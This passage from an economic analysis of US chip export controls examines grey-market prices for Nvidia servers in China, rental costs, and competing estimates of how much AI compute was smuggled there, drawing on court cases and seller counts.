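Large companies probably pay closer to the price for later delivery. The same employee said that orders through what he called regular channels start at 128 servers, which would cost about 1.3 billion yuan at the September price. Few of Shenzhen's middlemen have that much money. Applying the spot premium to all the smuggled servers bought in September would therefore probably overstate what the buyers paid. The average cost of the compute that developers use today should also include servers bought in late 2025, at a premium of about 1.2, because they are still running.

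### Quotes without servers

Server prices quoted in Shenzhen may not lead to sales, and the people quoting them may not have servers to sell. Zhou, a middleman, went there in August and had not completed a deal two months later. One evening he visited a hotel where owners of B300 servers were supposedly staying, and found forty or fifty other middlemen outside. The closest he came to a deal was with a seller who had one server in stock and would sell it only if the buyer also ordered about eight more for later delivery. A price for that server alone would leave out the additional order.

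Leiphone describes at least three or four deals in which sellers claimed to have servers in stock but had none. They asked for proof of funds and company documents to collect information about important Chinese companies' money, purchases and computing plans. Some buyers are fake too. One of Zhou's supposed customers sent him forged bank records, and another claimed to represent a local fire-protection association. Another broker showed Caijing police records from Hong Kong about a memory-chip order in which a middleman took more than 8 million yuan and fled abroad.

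These frauds probably make the prices noisier without pushing them consistently up or down. A fraudster who wants a company's documents has to name a believable price, so even a fake offer gives some information about what real servers cost. The ordinary gap between asking and selling prices is a bigger worry, but in a rising market sellers may not need to give discounts, and a quote a few weeks old may be too low.

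There are also fewer independent sources than articles. Pan and colleagues got the Chinese price from four anonymous people, two of whom also supplied the American price. Tom's Hardware, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trade wars* and Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* all retell the same Financial Times report, so they count as one observation. Retelling also introduces errors. Tom's Hardware converts 600,000 yuan into $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in another, but at Reuters' exchange rate it is about $88,000. The headline of Udinmwen's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (2026) calls the $2.8 million a "markup", although it is the whole price. Downing's headline calls the product a "rack", which can also mean a much larger Nvidia system with 72 chips.

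Reuters' April figure of 7 million yuan agrees fairly well with Caijing's reporting. It is at the top of the range that Caijing's contacts remembered for that month, 5.5 million to 7 million yuan. These prices imply an April premium of about 1.5 to 1.8.

Other evidence confirms that servers are actually sold, but gives less detail on price. An investor told Caijing about a data centre in Guizhou province with about 512 H200 servers, 128 H100 servers and 64 B300 servers, all rented to one large internet company. DIGITIMES reported that a single distributor had sold several hundred B200 servers for nearly $400 million. At the quoted prices of $420,000 to $490,000 each, that would be 820 to 950 servers, so the prices are at least compatible with the reported sales.

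Public procurement records are a promising source of price data because they list awarded contracts, but even an exact contract price doesn't show what the buyer paid for chips sold as part of a bundle. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group in Washington, includes a contract to supply four A100s to a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor, and the chips were part of a "communications management platform". Another entry combines Nvidia networking equipment with a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server in one lot.

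By early December, quoted prices may no longer have reflected actual sales. Fang (方, 2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, summarises a South China Morning Post report that B300 servers were selling for $3 million. But resellers in Shenzhen told the newspaper that they had run out, and that anyone who needed a server immediately would have to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. The Washington Post had found B300s openly on offer about a week earlier. Either the last stock sold quickly, or some of the sellers never had any.

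### Older chips, and why prices rose

The A100 is a useful check on the B300 prices because Nvidia launched it in 2020 and it should be losing value. According to Tom's Hardware, an A100 server instead rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan in mid-2026. If the server holds eight chips, the higher price is about $11,000 per chip, including the rest of the machine. A new A100 cost around $10,000 in 2023. The RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell card for workstations, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the first half of 2026. Small companies like it because its 96 gigabytes of memory can hold a fairly large model.

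The price of A100 servers tripled while the price of Blackwell B300 servers doubled. This suggests that the shortage spread to buyers who could not have afforded a Blackwell server. A premium calculated only from the price of Nvidia's best product would leave out the effect on these buyers.

Traders mostly blame the United States for the shortage. Pan and colleagues' sources traced it to the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia chips. Investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia followed, and Tom's Hardware reports that these investigations closed routes traders had relied on. This explanation fits the timing only partly, because the B300's price had been rising since early in the year, before the prosecution.

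Chinese demand was growing at the same time. Morgan Stanley found that by February and March, use of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba had risen as much as six- or sevenfold since December. Leiphone describes a large company in eastern China that was trying to buy B300s, possibly more than 10,000 of them. The company told some suppliers to serve it first and limited what they could sell to a rival. Without figures for the number of servers sold before and after March, nobody can separate the effect of stronger demand from that of scarcer supply.

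Rising component costs explain much less of the increase in China. Between late 2025 and April, the price of a B300 server rose by $50,000 in America and by about $410,000 in China. Even if component costs caused the entire American increase and added the same amount in China, they would account for only an eighth of the Chinese increase. If middlemen add a percentage rather than a fixed sum, the share is about a seventh.

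Events after BIS restricted overseas rentals in November are clearer evidence of the controls' effect. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China began offering thousands of B300s. The owners had meant many of them for data centres that serve Chinese customers. At about the same time, B300 servers in Shenzhen were selling for at least five times the American price. A worldwide shortage can't explain why servers were scarce in China while sellers elsewhere had a surplus.

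### What it costs to rent

Rents differed sharply from purchase prices. In September 2024, TrendForce (2024) reported a Financial Times finding that four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s. Similar services cost about $10 in the United States, so the price premium (the Chinese price divided by the US price) was 0.6. Industry sources took this as a sign that Nvidia chips were plentiful in China, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* describes the same finding as evidence of widespread smuggling. Cheaper electricity and staff, or small companies accepting thin profits, could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, developers who rented those servers paid nothing extra because of the controls.

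In April 2026, Reuters reported that rents for a B300 server had risen to as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. That is $4.76 per chip-hour at Reuters' exchange rate, with eight chips per server and 730 hours in a month.

It is hard to find the right foreign price to compare it with. *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), published in June by the financial site CFi (中财网), cited a research note in which the hourly rent of a B200 rose from $2.63 to $5.10. B300s cost about 14 percent more to rent than B200s in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the gap was the same in the spring, the foreign rent for a B300 was between $3.00 and $5.80, and the Chinese rent was between 0.8 and 1.6 times as high. The Financial Times survey in mid-2026 found that Chinese rents now matched or exceeded American ones, which is consistent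 with that range.

The November rule pushed rents in China and the United States in opposite directions. Fang reports that rents for B300s in China rose by nearly 10 percent from the middle of the month. In the United States they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, as data centres in Asia tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers. If rents in China were flat from October to mid-November, the ratio of Chinese to American rents rose by about 18 percent. Part of that increase comes from the fall in American rents, which does not raise costs for Chinese developers.

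These figures show how the premium changed but not its level, because they don't include a Chinese rent in yuan or dollars. The American rent is also uncertain. EconoTimes put the B300's "implied" rent at $10.85 on 28 November, about 50 percent more than the $7.19 in Fang's article. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its price for renting a B300 without a long contract from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October. An index of completed contracts and a company's price list can easily differ by that much. Both late-November sources show rents falling, and EconoTimes put the fall at 5.7 percent in a week.

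### Why buying costs so much more than renting

Normally the price of a machine and the rent it can earn stay roughly in line. If a B300 server were rented out continuously in either country, it might earn October's American rent of $7.72 per chip-hour. Before electricity and staff costs, an American owner who paid $550,000 would then recover the purchase price in about 12 months, while a Chinese owner who paid 17 million yuan would need about 56. Hardly anyone would buy a server on the Chinese terms just to rent it out.

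Part of the gap comes from using the spot price. At the September price for later delivery, 10.3 million yuan, the Chinese owner would need 34 months, still almost three times as long as the American owner would.

Landlords who bought servers early can afford to charge low rents. A Chinese owner who paid 4 million yuan would recover the money in about 13 months. The Guizhou investor's greatest regret is not buying more Nvidia servers while they were cheap. But landlords would presumably charge more if they could, whatever their servers had cost, so early purchases don't explain why rents are still low. Contracts partly explain it, since a customer who signed for a year in April is still paying April's rent.

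Competition from abroad seems more important. A Chinese developer who could rent chips in Malaysia at close to the American price had little reason to pay much more to rent them in China. Moving a server from Malaysia into China was much harder than renting one there, so foreign competition didn't hold down purchase prices in the same way. If this is right, rents in China should have risen once the November rule made foreign rentals harder to get, and they did. They should also keep rising as long as the rule holds, unless purchase prices fall to meet them.

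Server prices in China may also reflect what buyers expect to happen later, since a server provides compute for several years and a one-year contract covers only the coming year. Outside China, customers seem to expect the shortage to ease. Between May and November, the spot rent of a B200 rose by 28 percent, while the price of a one-year contract rose by 22 percent and that of a two-year contract by 14 percent, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. In China, the price of buying a server, the longest commitment, rose fastest, perhaps because some buyers expect the controls to tighten further.

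Others may be speculating. Caijing found restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners trying to trade B300s. This is risky, because President Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. A server bought for 17 million yuan could lose most of its value long before the 56 months are up.

Some developers will pay extra for a server they control, because no rental provider can cut off their access and their data stays on site. Sanctions risk leads other companies to rent instead. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books, which should increase demand for rentals and reduce demand for purchases.

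The premium on purchases therefore applies to developers who must own a server and need it now. For most of 2026, developers willing to rent faced far less difficulty.

### The legal route: H200s with a surcharge

The H200 licences that BIS has offered since January 2026 are a legal route with a known surcharge, the 25 percent tariff. If the seller passes on the whole tariff, the premium on the chips is 1.25. The premium on a complete server might be smaller if the tariff applies only to the chips. For example, a hypothetical $300,000 server containing $250,000 worth of chips would then incur a tariff of $62,500, or 21 percent of its price.

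The other conditions mostly limit quantity or add paperwork. The volume cap applies to the chips' combined TPP, according to *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. The laboratory tests only a representative sample, so testing should cost little per chip on a large order. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for American customers, and must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The buyer must check its own customers and secure the chips.

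Mortlock and colleagues expect some of this information to be hard to obtain. The promise about American orders could be the most difficult condition to meet. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in January that BIS could not approve any H200 licence in good faith, because American demand far exceeded supply. According to the research note that CFi cited in June, buyers of 1,000 GPUs were waiting 12 to 15 months, which supports her point about scarcity.

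BIS approved H200 exports, but at the end of April Pan and colleagues reported that Nvidia had shipped none because both governments, despite giving approvals, still disagreed about the conditions. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese customs officers were then told to block the chips at the border. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies. The H200s in the Guizhou data centre, and those that resellers in Shenzhen were offering in December, therefore probably came through the grey market.

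With no sales, the 1.25 premium has a weight of zero in the friction multiplier. The blocked route still affects the other prices, because a company that can't import H200s may bid for a smuggled B300 or an old A100 instead. Pan and colleagues' sources named uncertainty over the H200 as one reason the B300's price rose. Beijing therefore caused some of the B300 premium, though nobody has estimated how much.

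## How many chips were smuggled: court cases and seller counts

The friction multiplier depends on how much of China's compute is smuggled, as well as on the cost of smuggled chips, which we can infer from server prices. Analysts have to estimate the amount smuggled from the transactions that prosecutors and journalists happen to uncover. The most detailed attempt, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, gives a central estimate of about 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

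The estimate combines two calculations of the number of smuggled chips, one based on chips that left a permitted buyer outside China and the other on the people who sell them inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two results should be similar. Both calculations use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the arithmetic many times with random values for the uncertain inputs to get a range of possible results.

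### The list of alleged cases

For the first calculation, Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The listed cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The H100e figure is larger because many of the chips were B200s, which each count as roughly 2.5 H100e.

The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s. The two largest, the prosecution of people linked to Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000 H100e), make up 89 percent of the compute. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The total therefore depends mostly on how many chips reached China in these two cases.

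In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China*). Supermicro itself is not a defendant. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

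The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, including any servers that stayed in Southeast Asia. The $510 million covers only about three weeks of a scheme that allegedly ran for much longer, so neither figure is an estimate of the total smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that the true amount is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion because, according to the indictment, Company-1 couldn't store or use so many servers and most of them went to China.

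| Supermicro servers | Value | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1's alleged purchases, 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| Lowest amount that Epoch AI assumes reached China | $1.25 billion | 70,000 |
| Alleged shipments to China in April and May 2025 | $510 million | 29,000 |
| Amount proved at a trial by December 2026 | none | none |

The last column scales Epoch AI's conversion of the $2.5 billion in proportion, and that conversion is uncertain. Prosecutors gave a value for the servers, and Epoch AI converted it into an estimated 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If only a quarter were B200s, the 80,000 chips would equal 110,000 H100e.

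The courts have not settled the quantity either. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but the news reports of it, including *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026), repeat the prosecutors' $2.5 billion and mention no amount that Sun admitted. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang had not appeared in court by October 2026.

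On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced an expanded indictment that may affect the two largest entries on the list. It adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national accused of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and of conspiring with Liaw and Chang. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, says this appears to connect the earlier charges to Megaspeed. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.

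Epoch AI had treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate, partly because Megaspeed's reported suppliers didn't include Supermicro. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in Supermicro servers that prosecutors also attribute to Company-1, the list counts them twice. But the new charges also make it more likely that at least some of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Epoch AI had allowed for anything from none of them to all 50,000. Without new quantities, it is hard to say whether the indictment should lower the estimate or raise it.

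Confirmed amounts are much smaller. The only quantity on the list that Epoch AI attributes to a plea deal is 1,776 H100s, in a case involving the company Hao Global. That is 0.6 percent of the 282,000 H100e.

### From known cases to all cases

The list's total is too high if some allegations are false and too low if some smugglers have escaped notice. To correct for both, Epoch AI discounts the doubtful cases, multiplies by a general accuracy factor of about 80 percent, and divides by the detection rate, which is the share of all diverted compute that prosecutors or journalists have revealed.

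A simplified version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each range. For Supermicro, three quarters of the alleged servers reached China, which is 106,000 H100e. For Megaspeed, half the missing chips did, which is about 55,000. The other cases contribute about 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Multiplying by 80 percent leaves 153,000 H100e. With a detection rate of 25 percent, the total is:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100e

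The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that spread comes from the detection rate, as the simplified version shows:

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is accurate | Total after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25 percent | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60 percent | 470,000 | 255,000 |
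| 80 percent | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The table includes 60 percent because Epoch AI gives two versions of the range. The main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5. The discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but it changes the low end of the simplified calculation, which is 255,000 with an upper limit of 60 percent and 190,000 with an upper limit of 80.

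The 25 percent figure comes largely from analogy. Epoch AI looked at estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier transactions. For example, they may use a smuggler's records to find shipments that customs missed years earlier.

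Smuggling also seems difficult to detect. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants set out thousands of dummy servers for a company audit in August 2025 and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites press reports that a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that 2,400 H100s would be there if Nvidia's staff came to check, and that the chips left for China some weeks later. An analyst therefore can't assume that chips that passed an inspection stayed out of China.

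One way to judge a detection rate is to work out how much undiscovered smuggling it implies. After both discounts, the Supermicro case contributes about 85,000 H100e. A detection rate of 25 percent implies 460,000 H100e of undiscovered smuggling, equivalent to between five and six more schemes of that size. A rate of 10 percent implies the equivalent of 16 more, and a rate of 80 percent implies less than half of one. Sixteen seems like a lot, given how few companies make and sell these servers. Five or six is easier to believe, especially if much of the total comes from small operators who attract little attention. This check is too rough to distinguish a rate of 20 percent from one of 40.

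The detection rate also probably differs by year. Prosecutors filed the Supermicro charges in March 2026, long after BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1. Investigators have had less time to find chips smuggled in late 2025 than those smuggled in early 2024. Applying a single rate to the whole period may therefore overstate smuggling in 2024 and understate it in 2025.

### What more prosecutions mean

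The amount of smuggling that authorities discover is the total amount multiplied by the detection rate, so a rise in prosecutions alone does not show that smuggling has increased. Suppose, with invented figures, that smugglers move 400,000 H100e in one year and the authorities discover 100,000 of them, then discover 200,000 the next year. Smuggling may have doubled while the detection rate stayed at 25 percent, or it may have stayed the same while the detection rate doubled to 50 percent. It may also have fallen to 250,000 while the detection rate rose to 80 percent.

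Epoch AI's method tends to favour the first explanation because it doesn't automatically raise the detection rate when a new case appears. Each H100e added to the list raises the simplified estimate by 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2 H100e, so the Supermicro case alone adds about 340,000 H100e at the midpoint of its range. But uncovering a scheme that large is also evidence that investigators find large schemes. An analyst who accounted for this would also raise the detection rate, and the estimate would grow by less.

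More cases have appeared since April. Constantin reports that around the start of October, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to compute, the servers amount to about 17,000 H100e. If they left before 2026, adding them to the list would raise the simplified estimate by about 54,000. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions in total.

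Some of the increase in cases must reflect better enforcement, because BIS had so few enforcement resources to begin with. Grunewald and Fist put its enforcement budget at $55 million in 2024, when one officer handled investigations, inspections and outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. They estimated that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much as BIS could spend on enforcing the chip controls. According to BIS testimony to Congress, the enforcement budget was $122 million by July 2026, more than double the 2024 figure if the two cover the same activities.

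Prices can help separate the explanations. If prosecutions and the price premium rise together, enforcement is probably reducing supply, whereas a falling premium alongside more prosecutions suggests that smugglers are moving more chips. B300 prices rose after the March 2026 charges, which fits the first pattern, but this is weak evidence because Chinese demand was growing at the same time.

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, might also work for estimating the number of smuggling schemes. Biologists catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose that prosecutors find ten smuggling schemes, journalists independently find ten, and five are on both lists. Each group has found half of the other's cases, which suggests that each finds about half of all schemes and that there are about 20 in total.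 A small overlap would imply many more schemes.

The method requires analysts to know when two reports concern the same chips, and at present they often don't. The Financial Times found that traders sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in China between April and July 2025, many of them in Supermicro servers, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how many of these were also covered by the Supermicro indictment. Serial numbers would solve this problem. Journalists and prosecutors also read each other's work, so their discoveries aren't fully independent.

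### Counting the sellers

The second calculation avoids the detection rate by starting with the grey market inside China, where sellers need to be visible enough for customers to find them. In its simplest form, it is:

smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through the grey market

Grunewald and Fist developed this approach for 2024. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips and had been in contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist used a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150 sellers, roughly half to double the 70. They assumed that the average seller moves 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

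Epoch AI reused both ranges for 2024. For 2025, it widened the range for the number of sellers to 20–200 because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers during the period when Nvidia could not supply the H20, because one company reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that time. It assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through grey-market sellers and that users arrange the smuggling of the rest themselves.

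The middle of the first range is about 75 sellers and the middle of the second is about 1,560 chips a year. Multiplying them gives 117,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives about 143,000.

The volume per seller is the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist report an average of about 200 chips a year per seller across news stories, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would account for only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist used a higher figure because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because large professional smugglers may avoid reporters. Both reasons are sensible, but most of the estimated volume therefore comes from large sales inferred from a few examples. They also note that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make the examples unrepresentative.

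The range of simulated totals also depends on whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together. If one random draw sets the average volume for all 75 sellers, the total can be anything from 15,000 to 900,000 chips. If each seller gets a separate draw, the high and low volumes mostly cancel out, and the total is almost always close to 200,000. Epoch AI considers the first range unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically narrow. It therefore assumes that part of the variation is common to all sellers, because they face the same border checks and demand, and that the rest is specific to each seller.

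Counting sellers may also give a poor estimate of how many chips were smuggled. In the Shenzhen trade that Caijing described, dozens of middlemen were competing for the same few servers, and many had nothing to sell. If one broker sells a server to another, who sells it to a developer, adding up both brokers' sales counts its chips twice. The estimate could just as easily be too low, since a broker with a few large, loyal customers doesn't need to advertise and may be missed.

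Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. On one of the sites, listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips, which they round to 100,000 H100s. They regard the data as patchy and probably unreliable, and treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. Stock also doesn't measure sales, since a broker who claims to have 1,200 chips might sell that many every month or never sell any.

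### Why the combined estimate is higher than expected

The count of sellers gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The list of cases gives 530,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, which is closer to the seller figure even though Epoch AI put more weight on the cases, because indictments contain specific quantities. With that weighting, the estimate should be below 615,000, the midpoint of the two figures.

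This happens because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two simulations, and both distributions have a long tail of very high values. A small example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose each method is equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Its median is 500,000. Averaging one draw from each method produces nine equally likely combinations:

300,000; 400,000; 400,000; 500,000; 650,000; 650,000; 750,000; 750,000; 1 million

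The median, the fifth value, is now 650,000, although neither method has a median above 500,000, because a high draw from either method raises the average by more than a low draw lowers it. The range also narrows in practice, because the chance of getting 1 million falls from one in three to one in nine.

Averaging is reasonable if both methods are roughly right and their errors are independent, because the errors then partly cancel. But if one method is wrong, for example because most of the advertised sellers are fake, averaging mixes a good estimate with a bad one and makes the result look more certain than either estimate justifies. The alternative is to pick one method at random for each draw. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the median of that mixture at about 600,000 and its 90 percent interval at about 190,000 to 1.9 million. This wider interval seems to reflect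 the uncertainty more fairly.

Epoch AI also divides its annual totals into quarters. It splits the 2024 total according to how many H100s Nvidia made one quarter earlier, which puts 18 percent of the year's smuggling in the first quarter and 33 percent in the last. Because this growth is an assumption, the quarterly figures can't be used to test whether a rule change or an arrest affected smuggling that year.

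### Three estimates with shared inputs

Epoch AI's estimate is compatible with two earlier ones. Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS in June 2025, put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100e in the newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The table gives medians and 90 percent intervals as Epoch AI compiled them.

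| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Grunewald and Fist plus ChinaTalk | Both | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
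| Epoch AI | Both | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ less in chip counts than in H100e because the analysts disagree about which chips smugglers moved. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83 percent were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assumed 67 percent, with more A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed more Blackwell chips than Zakaria did. Zakaria also counted the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100e, but they come to only about 103,000 H100e using Grunewald and Fist's mix of chips.

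Zakaria's 90 percent interval for 2024 and 2025 combined is too wide if smuggling could have been unexpectedly high in one year and low in the other. Its lower end, 193,500, is exactly the sum of the lower ends for the two years, and its upper end is the sum of the upper ends. Adding the ends this way is correct only if both years are always extreme in the same direction.

The three estimates share many inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zakaria took the 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI built its count of sellers from their ranges. Both 2025 estimates also rely on the Financial Times report about the H20 period and on the Supermicro indictment. If the count of 70 sellers was wrong, or 1,000 chips a month was too high, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

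Epoch AI's list of cases depends least on the earlier work. It gives the other estimates some support, since its median of 530,000 is not far from Zakaria's 452,000. But assuming a detection rate of 50 percent would have cut that median by about half, and the evidence doesn't rule that rate out. Together, the three estimates provide perhaps as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

Another reason for caution is that these estimates have changed substantially as new information came out. In October 2023, CNAS's earlier working paper estimated a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Twenty months later, the same two authors estimated 140,000 for that year. The new information was mostly press reports of brokers selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. Zakaria's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000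 H100e after news of a single case, the Supermicro indictment.

That case also suggests that the original model emphasised the wrong kind of smuggler. Grunewald and Fist considered two routes. In one, many small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, between one and ten real cloud companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips directly and send 40 to 99 percent of them to China. They gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route was in large-scale use in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that their whole framework was wrong. Yet 89 percent of the compute on Epoch AI's list involves two very large buyers in Southeast Asia. Investigators may find large buyers more easily, and much of the alleged buying came after 2024. But if large orders do account for most smuggling, counting small sellers who advertise online is a poor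 way to estimate the total.

### Three percent of the world's compute or a third of China's

Analysts often report smuggling as a diversion rate, which is diverted chips as a share of a larger total. The choice of total changes the rate greatly. The next table uses ChinaTalk's figures for every other source of Chinese compute. For the world total, it uses the estimate of about 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI.

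| Smuggled compute as a share of | With Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e | With ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| World compute | 3 percent | 2 percent |
| Foreign chips in China | 59 percent | 50 percent |
| All chips in China | 33 percent | 25 percent |
| Chips in China and chips rented abroad | 22 percent | 16 percent |

About 3 percent of the world's AI compute was smuggled into China, and smuggled chips make up about half of the foreign chips that China has. The first figure measures how well the industry controls its sales, and the second measures how much China relies on smuggling. People who quote only one of them, as a chipmaker or a critic of BIS might, usually want the controls to look either fully effective or useless.

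Grunewald and Fist use a different total, the compute that China acquired in 2024 alone. They estimate that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the compute acquired for training models (with an interval of 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the compute acquired for running them (1 to 30 percent). The second share is lower because legal H20 imports added more to China's capacity for running models than for training them. The intervals are so wide that smuggling could have been trivial or a major source of supply.

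The right total for the friction multiplier is all the compute that Chinese developers use, including what they rent abroad (the last row of the table). Ideally it would count only working chips, but ChinaTalk points out that nobody knows how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair smuggled ones.

The multiplier depends less on the amount of smuggling than one would expect from the debate about it. Suppose smuggled compute costs 1.8 times the normal amount and all other compute costs 1.2 times. With Epoch AI's lower figure of 290,000 H100e, smuggled chips make up 11 percent of the total and the multiplier is 1.26. With its upper figure of 1.6 million, they make up 40 percent and the multiplier is 1.44. Smuggling is more than five times as large in the second case, but average costs are only about 14 percent higher. The two cases differ far more under the no-access test.

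The quantity matters more when smuggled chips are very expensive. If they cost four times the normal price, the same two figures give multipliers of 1.5 and 2.3. But the high prices came in 2026, and the estimates end in December 2025, when the price premium on a B300 server was only about 1.2. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations could have reduced the flow, so smugglers may have moved far fewer chips once prices rose. Combining the 2025 quantity with late-2026 prices would probably overstate how much the controls cost Chinese developers.

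## Trade statistics and company records

Both of Epoch AI's smuggling calculations depend on guesses about unobserved activity. Trade statistics might help avoid those guesses, because customs offices record goods whether or not anyone suspects a crime. If two countries report different amounts for the same trade, or a company imports more chips than it has installed, the difference may come from diversion or from how the goods were recorded. For AI chips, it is usually hard to tell which.

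### Missing imports

Economists call the comparison of two countries' records of the same trade "mirror statistics". The best-known example concerns tax evasion. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared what Hong Kong reported exporting to China in 1998 with what China reported importing from Hong Kong, for about 1,660 types of product. For each product they calculated:

gap = ln(exports reported by Hong Kong) − ln(imports reported by China)

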